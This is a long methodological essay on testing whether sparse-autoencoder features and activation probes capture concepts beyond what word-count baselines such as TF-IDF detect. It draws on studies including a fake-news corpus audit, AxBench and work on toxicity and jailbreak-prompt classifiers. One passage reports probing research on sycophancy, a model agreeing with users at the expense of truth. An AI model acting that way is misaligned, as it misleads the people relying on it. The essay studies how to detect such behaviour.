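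In the top row of the table, Gallifant and colleagues compare logistic regression on SAE features with both TF-IDF and a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's raw activations. Comparisons across rows can also be informative, but only in one direction. Beating the full TF-IDF classifier on new documents is a hard test for a single feature, so a win is informative and a loss is not surprising.

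### Who writes the keyword list

People are surprisingly bad at choosing keywords by hand. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, to list words that would select the tweets about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare" and leave out the rest. The participants could look at a sample, and their median list had 8 words. No two people wrote the same list, and 66% of the 149 different words appeared on only one person's list. In a second task, about the Boston Marathon bombings, that share was 59%.

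The participants would have recognised most of the words they left out, since nearly all the words on the combined lists are plainly related to the topic. King and colleagues connect these omissions to a known effect in memory research, in which having a few items of a set in mind makes it harder to recall the others. The average sentiment of the tweets about the bombings also varied with the list used to select them, from strongly negative to fairly positive.

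A feature might therefore outperform one person's list but not another's. It helps to have several people write lists independently, merge the lists, and report each list's score alongside the merged list's. King and colleagues suggest having a person choose from words generated by a program. The program trains classifiers to distinguish documents that are certainly about the concept from a larger pool of unsorted ones. Pool documents that the classifiers assign to the first set are probably about the concept too. The program then ranks words by how well they separate those documents from the rest of the pool. In a test on the Boston tweets without human help, the top 25 words included "prayforboston", "fbi" and "terrorist", but also "video" and "made", which a person would need to remove. For a baseline, the pool should contain only training documents.

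Keyword lists written by experts have problems too. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes keyword dictionaries for a central bank's summaries of its meetings with firms. The dictionaries miss relevant terms, match words used in another sense, and can go out of date when the house style changes. Still, when the bank's researchers compared the keyword method and a language model with the consensus of three experts on 600 paragraphs, both were highly accurate. The paper attributes this to the summaries, which follow a template and are carefully edited. We expect the same kind of list to be less accurate on social media posts.

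A language model can also write the list. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a model labelled sentences and prompts it for rules of at most ten keywords or text patterns each, with a preference for general ones. The sentences in such a prompt count as training data, but the model can also work from only a definition of the concept, which requires no labels.

A word list taken from the feature's own description tests only whether the feature does more than detect the words in that description. For a feature described as "building fires", the list would be "building", "fire" and their plurals. A feature that outperforms this list may still do worse than a list written by a firefighter.

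Whoever writes the keyword list should finish it before anyone looks at the test documents. Otherwise, they could use the list's mistakes on the test set to keep adding words until it outperforms the neural feature, or stop early if they want the feature to do better.

### Preparing the text

Standard settings can discard the parts of a text that a feature responds to. scikit-learn's default tokeniser ignores punctuation and one-letter words, so the baseline has no counts for question marks or "I". A feature that is high on questions or first-person writing will then beat the baseline for a trivial reason. Counting punctuation marks as terms and keeping common function words, including "I", fixes this. Terms of two or three words capture some negation and fixed phrases, and short character sequences capture word endings and misspellings.

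An n-gram baseline is not always stronger than a single-word baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicts which capabilities a user's request calls for. On its ordinary test set, an n-gram classifier reached 86.0% joint accuracy over the labels, compared with 83.3% for single words. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, single words did better, with 38.6% compared with 35.9% for n-grams.

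It therefore makes sense to run several variants and compare the feature with the best one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest baseline, and reports the difference in percentage points. Its baselines include the majority class and a TF-IDF classifier with added inputs such as a human-assigned category. The added inputs make this classifier harder to beat than one that uses words alone, but if a probe loses to it, the reason may be the category rather than the words.

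### Tuning and leakage

Regularisation strength can decide which method scores best. Papariello, Bampoulidis and Lupu (2020), in *On the Replicability of Combining Word Embeddings and Retrieval Models*, repeated experiments in which a new way of combining word embeddings (learned vectors for words) had outperformed other methods. They tried many regularisation strengths for every method, including a TF-IDF classifier with 5,000 terms. In separating subjective from objective sentences, TF-IDF reached 89.3% and the best embedding method 89.5%, which is well within the variation between runs. In separating positive from negative film-review sentences, TF-IDF reached 75.9% and the best embedding method 72.4%.

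The same value of C penalizes a word classifier more heavily than an SAE-feature classifier when the TF-IDF entries are much smaller than the feature activations. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, uses TF-IDF vectors of length 1 with about 190 non-zero entries each, so a typical entry is 1/√190, or 0.07. A word with that entry needs a weight of 14 to change the log-odds by 1. An SAE feature with an activation of 10 needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds very little to an L2 penalty. The audit deliberately fixed C at 1, and its logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.981. A linear support vector machine, which uses a different loss, reached 0.990 on the same vectors, so the penalty was probably too strong for the logistic regression.

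The word baseline and the neural probe should each have their own C, chosen by cross-validation, which means training on part of the training documents and checking on the rest in rotation. Both should also be tuned with similar effort. If a researcher tries thirty layers and three pooling methods for the neural feature, they should try more than one version of the word baseline, and neither search may use the test set. With few documents, the probe should also have fewer inputs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has 784 items and 2,048-entry activation vectors, so it reduces each vector to the 16 directions of greatest variation before training its probe.

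The vectoriser, which builds the vocabulary and the idf weights, should use only the training documents. Otherwise, information about which words occur in the test set enters the baseline. The effect is usually small because no labels are involved. Choosing terms by their correlation with the label before splitting the data is far more damaging. Cross-validation requires rebuilding the vocabulary and repeating the selection for every fold.

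Duplicate documents make a word classifier look too good in comparison with a single feature and one threshold. The classifier has thousands of weights, so it can memorise a document through its rare words and recognise the same document in the test set, which the single feature can't do. A researcher should remove duplicates before splitting the data. Exact matching misses rewritten and partly copied articles, which need a separate search.

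The word classifier and the probe should also train on the same number of labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorts texts into ten emotions, using the same split and tuning procedure for its word classifier and probes. TF-IDF reached 54.6% and the best probe 63.6%. When trained on 80 examples per emotion instead of 320, the probe still reached 58.7%. That reduction did not reverse the result, but a researcher can only know this by trying several training set sizes.

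Shuffling the training labels is an easy check on the whole procedure. With shuffled labels, the probe in *From Encoding to Generation* dropped to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A clearly higher score would have suggested a leak.

### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

The baseline is worth running before looking at any feature, because it can expose an unsuitable dataset. The corpus in Verma's audit, known as ISOT or "Fake and Real News", contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers routinely report accuracies above 98% on it. Such high accuracy is odd, because deciding whether a story is true usually requires evidence from outside the story.

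The audit counts one- and two-word terms that occur in at least five documents but no more than 90% of all documents. It removes common English words, keeps the 50,000 most frequent terms, and replaces each count with 1 + ln(count) so that repetition matters less. Of four linear classifiers, the one that did best on the validation documents had a test accuracy of 99.1% and an F1 of 0.990. Verma then used logistic regression to find out what explains such scores.

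| What the classifier gets | F1 for fake articles |
|---|---|
| The subject label only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Headline and article | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicates | 0.987 |
| The same, without Reuters tags but with duplicates | 0.989 |
| Without duplicates or Reuters tags | 0.981 |
| Also without the 100 strongest words | 0.960 |
| Also without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.926 |

The subject label gives a perfect score because the real articles cover two subjects and the fake ones cover six others. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Without de-duplication, 19.4% of the test documents are exact copies of training documents. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowers F1 by only 0.012, so the 99% score depends little on them.

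The remaining difference between real and fake articles is the publishers' house style. The strongest signs of a real article are news agency conventions such as "said", the names of weekdays and the heading "factbox". The strongest signs of a fake one are web publishing terms such as "video", "featured image" and "getty images". The last two rows of the table show that no short list of words accounts for the result. The headline alone gives an F1 of 0.927, and 543 training documents are enough to reach 0.933.

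The deletion test removed words from the classifier's vocabulary but not from the articles. A language model given those articles would still have all thousand words in its input, so this result can't show what a neural feature would do without them.

Verma next changed the test documents. In one test, the classifiers trained on earlier articles and classified later ones. In another, the training and test articles had different subject labels. Only 12% of the test articles in the second test were fake, compared with 46% in the ordinary test, and a smaller share of fake articles lowers F1 even if the classifier is as good as before. The audit therefore also computes F1 on samples with the original share of fake articles, and average precision, which is high if the fake articles rank above the real ones. Verma ran the same tests on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

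| Test articles | Average precision, word classifier | Average precision, DistilBERT | F1 at the original mix, word classifier | F1 at the original mix, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later dates | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Other subjects | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The neural model was better on familiar subjects and much worse on others. This drop didn't show up in its validation score because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles. The subject labels also correspond to different publications, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the change in subject.

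The last test used LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On its 1,267 test statements, the AUROC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best word classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than labeling every statement real, which is correct 56.4% of the time. Models that classified the articles almost perfectly had learned almost nothing that helped with LIAR. However, the statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so the format changed as well as the source.

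No publisher in the corpus supplies both true and false articles, so a detector of falsehood and a detector of Reuters style would get the same score on it. This applies whether the detector is a word classifier, a language model or a single SAE latent. A latent that matches the "fake" label on 95% of these articles could be a latent for image credits.

### Annotation artefacts

The classifier given only the subject label has well-known predecessors in research on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. As Verma recounts, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues showed in 2018 that models did much better than chance when given only the second sentence. This should have been impossible, since the answer depends on how the two sentences relate.

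The cause was how people had written the second sentences. If writers often add "not" when asked for a contradiction, a model can predict the label from that word without any reasoning. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, and separately Niven and Kao, found that language models which seemed competent at such tasks also depended on similar shallow cues.

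These experiments withheld information that the task should require and measured how well a classifier did without it. A word baseline does the same for a concept dataset by withholding word order and context. Its results are less clear-cut to interpret, because a text about a fire can be expected to contain words about fire, whereas the second sentence alone should not reveal whether it contradicts the first.

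### When words predict the label almost perfectly

A word classifier that is right on nearly every document leaves little for a test of a feature to work with. Let y be the label, w the word classifier's answer and f the feature's answer. The feature can agree with one of y and w and not the other only on documents where y and w differ, so

|P(f = y) − P(f = w)| ≤ P(w ≠ y)

The best word classifier in the fake-news audit misclassified 68 of 7,766 test documents (0.9%). A feature that matched the labels on 95% of these documents would match the classifier's predictions on between 94.1% and 95.9% of them, so its accuracy would not show whether it tracked the concept or the vocabulary.

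The 68 documents could in principle distinguish the two explanations, which predict different answers on them. But a nearly perfect classifier tends to fail on strange documents, including mislabeled ones, so a feature that disagrees with the label there may well be right. It is better to collect a few hundred hard negatives, along with positives that avoid the usual words.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had this problem with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A TF-IDF classifier on the responses of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions. Probes on the model's activations scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, and the paper acknowledges that they may partly rely on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the TF-IDF classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the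 probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. This gap supports the claim that the probes found something this TF-IDF classifier missed, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the activations hold information "beyond what is present in the text".

### When words predict the label badly

A poor score from the word baseline can make people too confident in the neural feature. *Forgotten Words* (2026), on detecting dementia in Filipino and English speech, uses TF-IDF logistic regression to test how well words alone can do the task, and treats a weak score as a sign that the task needs contextual modelling. A weak score can also have several more mundane causes.

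A low baseline score may mean that the classifier had too little training data. Verma's logistic regression had an F1 of 0.68 with 135 training documents and 0.98 with 27,177 documents and the same settings. Someone with only the smaller set could have concluded that fake news is an abstract property that word counts can't detect, when a news agency's style was enough to tell the classes apart.

Preprocessing and the penalty can also lower the score. A change of language between training and test can lower it too, because the test documents then contain words for which the classifier has no weights. Noisy labels limit every method. If 15% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector agrees with only 85% of them. The label may also follow another surface property that word counts miss, such as length, layout or the order of two words. A feature that tracked one of these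 would easily beat the baseline without being abstract.

If a word baseline scores poorly but a neural method does well on the same documents and labels, noise and lack of data are less likely to explain the poor score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found this for sentiment, where its neural score had an AUROC of 0.97, 13 points ahead of TF-IDF. Hopelessly noisy labels therefore can't explain the weaker TF-IDF score, but a more flexible function of the words might still close the gap.

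A second word-level method can help show whether the first was badly built. In the emotion study, *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe on the model's initial token embeddings, which carry no context from other tokens, reached 54.5%, and TF-IDF reached 54.6%. When two such different methods score almost the same, poor tuning of one is less likely to explain the result, though both are still linear.

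### Datasets that limit leakage

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the artefacts while building datasets for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. It uses 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the passage's sentence structure.

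In one template, a character named Miss Anstice says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the ambition text based on it, a speaker announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and in the paired text, another speaker wants the followers to see a post. Because the two texts share a structure, a classifier should gain little from sentence length or the presence of dialogue.

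GPT-4o then relabelled all the texts, using a prompt that the researchers had refined until its labels matched at least 90% of several hundred human labels. They kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. The final ambition dataset had 11,854 texts.

Vocabulary still gave much of the answer away. The researchers trained a probe on the average of a text's token embeddings in Llama-3-8B, taken before any layer of the model had combined them, and it was 87% accurate for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues compare this to a bag of words, and for a linear probe the comparison is exact. Let eₜ be the embedding of token t, cₜ the number of times it occurs, N the length of the text, and v and b the probe's weights and constant. The probe computes

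z = v · (1/N) Σ cₜeₜ + b = Σ (cₜ/N)(v · eₜ) + b

The probe computes a weighted sum of token frequencies in which token t has the weight v · eₜ. It is a word classifier with 4,096 parameters instead of one per token. For comparison, probes on the last token's activations were 91% accurate at layer 15 and 92% at the final layer.

The word score can still reach 87% after such careful construction because the templates address only one of two kinds of leakage. They suppress accidental cues, like the image credits in the fake-news corpus, but not words such as "aim" that people normally use to talk about ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues also note that they checked only samples for adherence to the templates, and that one model wrote all the texts, so subtler patterns may remain. Other synthetic concept datasets, such as the one in the AxBench benchmark, should also be checked with a word baseline.

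Separating a concept from its usual vocabulary requires documents that contain one without the other. *Structured but Silent* attempts this with 220 misleading requests. On these, the probe of Llama 3.1 8B beat the best word baseline by 22 percentage points, compared with 8 on the ordinary test set. But the probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, so the misleading words still affected it substantially, though less than they affected the baselines.

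Longer texts offer another way to separate the two. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, only two of which express the concept. A probe on the latest word's activations rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the average of all activations up to that point barely responded. They take this as evidence that the model's inference of concepts goes beyond a bag of words. But the average is at a disadvantage because by the end of a story it covers 32 sentences, nearly all of them irrelevant. A word classifier that counts only the words of the current sentence would be a fairer comparison, and given the 87% on short texts, it might follow the concept fairly well.

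## Experiments that compare classification scores

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the units and found that one unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, carried most of the information about sentiment. With a fitted threshold, this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of the film reviews in the IMDB test set, slightly more than the 91.87% that a strong n-gram classifier had reached using sequences of up to three words. A logistic regression on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

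The lead of 0.43 percentage points amounts to about 108 of the 25,000 test reviews. If the two methods made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be 0.24 points, so the two are nearly tied. The result is still remarkable for a classifier that uses one number per review. But it doesn't show how the unit computes that number, because a running tally of words such as "superb" and "dull" would also do well on film reviews.

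Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and trained a classifier on the remaining units. It did about as well as a classifier that included the neuron. A classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The network therefore holds information about sentiment in many units, and the sentiment neuron is a convenient summary of it.

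Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state, from which researchers read the unit, is very sensitive to the last words of a text. The unit's value therefore depends on where words appear, which a bag of words ignores, but this sensitivity to the last words hardly helps in measuring the sentiment of a whole review.

### AxBench

Results for one unit and one concept are weak evidence for general conclusions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts in each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Both are open models from Google, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts are automatically generated descriptions of SAE latents, ranging from debugging tools to the word "root" in mathematics.

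Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive texts, and Gemma wrote the negative ones. The test set has another 36 positive and 36 negative texts per concept. Some of the test negatives are hard negatives built from words with several meanings. For the mathematical "root", a hard negative could be a text about tree roots.

The word baseline splits each text at the spaces, counts the resulting words and fits a regularised logistic regression. It is a simple version of the word classifier, with no idf weights and no n-grams. Splitting at spaces also makes "root" and "root," two different terms. The main neural methods are these:

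- The matched SAE latent is the one whose description supplied the concept. It needs no labels.
- The selected SAE latent is the one that best separates the 144 training texts, whatever its description.
- Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation vector of the negative texts from that of the positive texts. A token's score is the dot product of its activation vector with this difference.

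| Method | Mean AUROC, four settings | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| Selected SAE latent | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Matched SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.755 |

The word classifier and the selected latent score almost the same on average. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the word classifier scores 0.020 higher. It never uses the model's activations, but its score still changes between settings because each setting has its own list of concepts. Small differences in AUROC between two layers can therefore come from the concepts rather than the layers.

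Tying with the word classifier is a respectable result for the latent. Both methods use the same 144 labels, but the word classifier uses them to fit a weight for every word, while the latent method uses them only to choose a latent. The tie is less impressive as evidence that the latent can do something word-based methods can't. Difference-in-means beats the word classifier by 0.028, but it fits thousands of numbers to the labels, one for each entry of the activation vector.

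### From 0.695 to 0.917

The gap between the two SAE rows is far larger than the gap between the word classifier and the selected latent. This seems odd at first, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts to fit the latent's description, so a latent with an accurate description should have activated on them.

Part of the explanation may be that latents often don't fire. If a latent's activation is treated as binary, its AUROC is the average of its recall on the two classes. A latent that never fires on negative texts but fires on only 39% of positive ones would therefore score 0.695, as would one that fires on 70% of the positives and 31% of the negatives. The first latent's description is too broad (the latent may respond to one phrase within a larger topic), while the second's is inaccurate. A mean AUROC can't distinguish these cases, and the 500 latents presumably include both.

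The selected latents average an AUROC of 0.917 on test texts that were not used to choose them, so luck in the selection can't account for the higher score. If all 16,384 latents were useless, the best would score roughly 0.69 on 144 training texts by chance, assuming graded scores without ties, but about 0.5 on the test texts.

The SAE usually contains a latent that detects the concept well, but the automatic descriptions are a poor guide to which latent that is. Someone who searches a public list of descriptions for "building fire", takes the matching latent and finds that it classifies worse than word counts has mostly tested the description. They can instead choose the latent by its performance on labelled documents, but this gives up the main advantage of having descriptions, which is that no labelled documents are needed.

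The selected latent only has to separate these positive texts from these negative ones, so it need not detect the described concept either. A latent for mathematical writing in general could separate the texts for the concept "root in mathematical contexts" if few of the negative texts are about mathematics.

### What the word classifier may have learned

Word counts score high even though the test includes hard negatives. *AxBench* suggests that this is because of biases in the generated texts. This is plausible, since a language model asked to write about a concept tends to repeat the obvious words for it, while a person writing about a fire at work may never use the word "fire".

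A second bias arises because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts but not the negative ones. A word classifier can learn expressions common in GPT-4o-mini's writing alongside the vocabulary of the concept, much as the classifiers in Verma's fake-news audit learned the habits of a news agency. The search for the best SAE latent can also select one that responds to these expressions. How much this improves scores on the test texts depends on who wrote the test negatives and in what style.

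The hard negatives appear only in the test data. The training data may therefore contain "root" in many positive texts and hardly any negative ones, which gives the word classifier no basis for learning that "tree" should count against the concept. The neural methods aren't trained on hard negatives either, but the activations they use may already distinguish the two senses of "root".

The average over all test negatives does not show how large this advantage is. Suppose that half of the test negatives were hard and the word classifier ranked every ordinary one correctly. An overall AUROC of 0.914 would then correspond to 0.83 on the hard ones. A neural method with the same overall score could have made its errors on different texts. The AUROC on hard negatives alone would be more useful than the overall AUROC for deciding whether a feature responds to a word or to its meaning.

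*AxBench* describes the score of a text as the maximum over its tokens in one place and as the mean in another, and the instructions in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository don't make clear which one produced the published scores. The choice affects only the neural methods' scores, since the word classifier needs no pooling across tokens, but it could affect an advantage of 0.028.

*PoolBench* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect of pooling. It fixes the corpus, the layer and the direction-finding method (difference-in-means) and varies only the pooling, across 18 effective strategies, so it can attribute any change in AUROC to pooling. It sets 0.05 in advance as the smallest difference it can reliably detect. Difference-in-means leads the word classifier by less than that, although an average over 500 concepts is more precise than a result for one.

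Balanced test sets also make every method in the table look better than it would in a search for something rare. The repository therefore includes a second evaluation with 100 negative texts for every positive one. AUROC wouldn't change much, but precision would fall. If a detector marks 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, then 90% of the texts it marks contain the concept when the classes are equal in size. With 36 positives and 3,600 negatives, it marks about 32 texts correctly and 360 wrongly, so only 8% of the marked texts contain the concept.

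### Regions instead of latents

A later method, from Rumbelow's *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), did beat bag of words with a single detector chosen using the labels, at least at one layer. The method groups activation vectors into regions instead of rebuilding them from latents. It reads a stream of activations, subtracts a common centre from each, and scales the result to length 1. If the new vector is close enough to the exemplar, or anchor, of an existing region, it joins that region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new one. The process stops when a whole batch produces no new region.

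None of this uses labels. For each AxBench concept, Rumbelow then scores every text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its token activations and the region's representative, which is either the exemplar or the average of the region's members. The region with the best AUROC on the 144 training texts becomes the detector. AxBench selects SAE latents by the same rule, and Rumbelow explicitly uses maximum pooling.

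The results below are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where the word classifier scored 0.931.

| Regions available | Test AUROC, region average | Test AUROC, exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

Only one of the ten configurations beats bag of words, and its lead is just 0.006, so it is safer to say that it does about as well as bag of words than that it does better. The lead is probably a little inflated because this configuration is the best of ten on the test set. It also may not hold for a new sample of concepts. If the difference between the two methods varied across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over 500 concepts would have a standard error of 0.0045.

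The comparison with the selected SAE latent, at 0.911, is more favourable. One possible reason, unrelated to how well either method captures concepts, is that the latent produces many tied scores. Cosine similarity gives almost every text a different score, whereas an SAE latent gives zero to every text on which it is inactive. Ties between positive and negative texts count half in the AUROC, which lowers a latent's result substantially if it misses many positives.

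The bottom row is the most informative about what a detector represents. With 226 regions and 500 concepts, many concepts must share a detector, yet the mean AUROC is 0.889, close to that of latents chosen from a list of 16,384. A region that serves two or three concepts can't represent each of them specifically, but it can still score well if it only has to separate texts on roughly the right subject from texts on other subjects. A high AUROC on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector matches the description, whether the detector is a region, a latent or a list of words.

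### All the features at once

Features look better when a classifier can use all of them. Gallifant and colleagues compared the full set of SAE features with TF-IDF, mostly on safety tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and toxic messages, but also on classifying customer queries. They used three Gemma 2 models and SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents.

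The feature classifiers often had a higher macro F1 than TF-IDF. Features from the middle layers tended to do slightly better than those from early or late layers, and the two 9B models averaged above 0.85. The paper shows TF-IDF as a single line across a chart, without a score for each task, so the size of the lead on any one task is unclear. The features also had more chances to do well, because three models, three layers and two SAE widths make 18 combinations, even before any choice of pooling.

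Summing the activations over all tokens and recording only which features fired worked about as well as more elaborate pooling. The classifier's input was then a kind of bag of features, with a yes or no for each of tens of thousands of features and no record of their order. It differs from a bag of words because the language model has already processed the text. For instance, one feature may respond to ten ways of making a threat, so a classifier trained on a few labelled examples of some of them can also recognize the others.

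This result is consistent with AxBench, where word counts matched the best latent. AxBench used one latent per concept, while Gallifant and colleagues used thousands and learned a weight for each from the labels. A single latent can do worse than word counts while the full set does better, because useful information is spread across latents that are each poor detectors. In an early example, 100 random units captured sentiment better than the sentiment neuron.

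A higher score than TF-IDF from a classifier that uses thousands of features is also very little evidence about what any one feature represents. The classifier could place small weights on latents for rude words, exclamation marks and second-person pronouns, none of which represents toxicity. The result shows that the model's activations, as encoded by the SAE, are better inputs than TF-IDF for learning these labels.

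Fifty SAE features sometimes did as well as the full set. In the multilingual toxicity experiments, Gallifant and colleagues also selected the 10, 20 or 50 features with the largest difference in mean activation between the classes. At layer 31 of the instruction-tuned 9B model, the top 50 had a macro F1 of 0.77 and the full set 0.75. The full set usually had the highest peak scores, but the small selections did better on average across settings. The SAE features also did little better than the raw activations. At layer 20 of the base 9B model, the full feature set averaged 0.794 and a probe on the raw activations averaged 0.792.

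### From English to other languages

Gallifant and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on English texts and tested it on texts in four other languages. The results are the study's strongest evidence against a simple vocabulary explanation. The figures below are F1 scores for the base 9B model, except in the last column, which gives the overlap between the 20 most important features in English and in the other language. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

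| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the same language | Overlap of the top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

A word classifier trained on English could use almost nothing in a Russian text except numbers, emoji and the occasional borrowed name. A score of 0.888 must therefore come from features that respond to both languages, and such features can't be detectors for particular English words.

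The Chinese result is much weaker. Its macro F1 of 0.592 may be only a little above guessing, depending on the mix of classes. The four languages rank in the same order by overlap as by transfer, and this also holds for the instruction-tuned 9B model. An overlap of 0.237 corresponds to about eight shared features out of 20, and 0.061 to about two. Four languages are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that transfer depends on how much the classifier relies on features that are active in both languages.

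A feature that responds to insults in English and Russian may still be only a bilingual list of words. A researcher could test for this by translating the Russian texts into English and running the English TF-IDF classifier on them. Gallifant and colleagues trained SAE-feature classifiers on translated texts and got almost the same F1 for Russian (0.886), but they report no TF-IDF result for either form of transfer. If TF-IDF on translations also reached about 0.88, the features would have supplied a built-in translation of toxic vocabulary, which would be useful in practice but would not be evidence of a more abstract concept of toxicity.

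### One feature and the full set on the same texts

AxBench and the safety tasks differ in their texts, labels and metrics as well as in the number of features used. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid these other differences by using the same task, detecting machine-written text, both to set thresholds on single SAE features and to train a classifier on the full set. The informal GPT-2 experiment on AI-written abstracts also varied the number of inputs while keeping the texts fixed.

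This design shows how much of the full set's score a single feature accounts for. It works best alongside word baselines of matching size. Suppose the best single feature is 75% accurate, the best single word 60%, and both full sets 95%. A study that reported only the full sets would find no difference, and one that compared the single feature with the full vocabulary would make the feature look like a failure. Both would miss that it takes multiple words to match the accuracy of that one feature.

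Which method scores higher can also depend on how a study averages over topics. In MonoTM, a topic-model study from September 2026, raw words have the higher micro F1 and neural features have the higher macro F1. In an invented example of how this can happen, 900 of 1,000 documents are about a common topic and 100 are about a rare one.

| | Common topic correct | Rare topic correct | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
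|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 880 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.920 | 0.728 |
| Features | 840 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 0.915 | 0.795 |

The word classifier labels more documents correctly overall, but the feature classifier finds far more of the documents on the rare topic. When a topic has few labelled documents, the training set contains only part of the topic's vocabulary, while a feature may already group words that the training set never links. That would explain an advantage for features on rare topics, but so would a difference in thresholds. A feature classifier that assigned rare topics more readily could gain macro F1 and lose micro F1 without any better information. Choosing a threshold for each topic on the training documents, for both methods, would separate the two explanations.

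### 113 datasets without a word baseline

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of SAE features as classifiers, but it has no word-based baseline. It compares probes on SAE latents with probes on the same model's raw activations across 113 datasets with yes/no labels. It focuses on conditions where readable features might be expected to help: few labelled examples, rare positives, wrong labels in the training data, and test texts that differ from the training texts.

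In some datasets the SAE probes did better. To test whether this would help in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to choose one method from a set for each dataset. Adding SAE probes to the set didn't consistently improve the test results. The SAE also seemed helpful at first for finding mislabelled data and for combining evidence from many tokens, but the researchers then built better baselines from the raw activations, and these did about as well.

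This is less surprising given that the SAE computes its latents from those same activations. The SAE can help only by making the information in the activations easier to find with limited data, and it can lose some of that information because its reconstruction is imperfect.

All of the study's baselines use the language model's activations, which already draw on context and on everything the model learned in training. The study therefore doesn't show how SAE latents compare with keywords. Where SAE latents tie with raw activations, a TF-IDF classifier might well have tied with both if a few words give the label away, but both neural methods could be far ahead of it if the label depends on word order. Using the 113 datasets as evidence that features are no better than keywords would require running a keyword classifier on them.

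### Does a classification score test the representation?

A related negative result from Google DeepMind led to an argument about what such scores measure. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations did extremely well. A single SAE latent was not enough to classify even prompts like those in training. A probe on a small set of latents worked on familiar prompts but did worse than the raw-activation probe on new ones.

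Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this experiment doesn't test whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or completely. In his view, an SAE could split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, and a probe on a few latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

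The running example shows how a perfect feature can score badly. Suppose an SAE has one flawless latent for fires and another for buildings, and the label is "building fire". If half of the negative documents are about forest fires and the rest mention no fire, the fire latent is active on every positive and half the negatives, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. A classifier that uses forty words about urban firefighting could easily do better. A probe that combines both latents solves the problem, but a probe on the raw activations can too, in which case the SAE doesn't improve accuracy.

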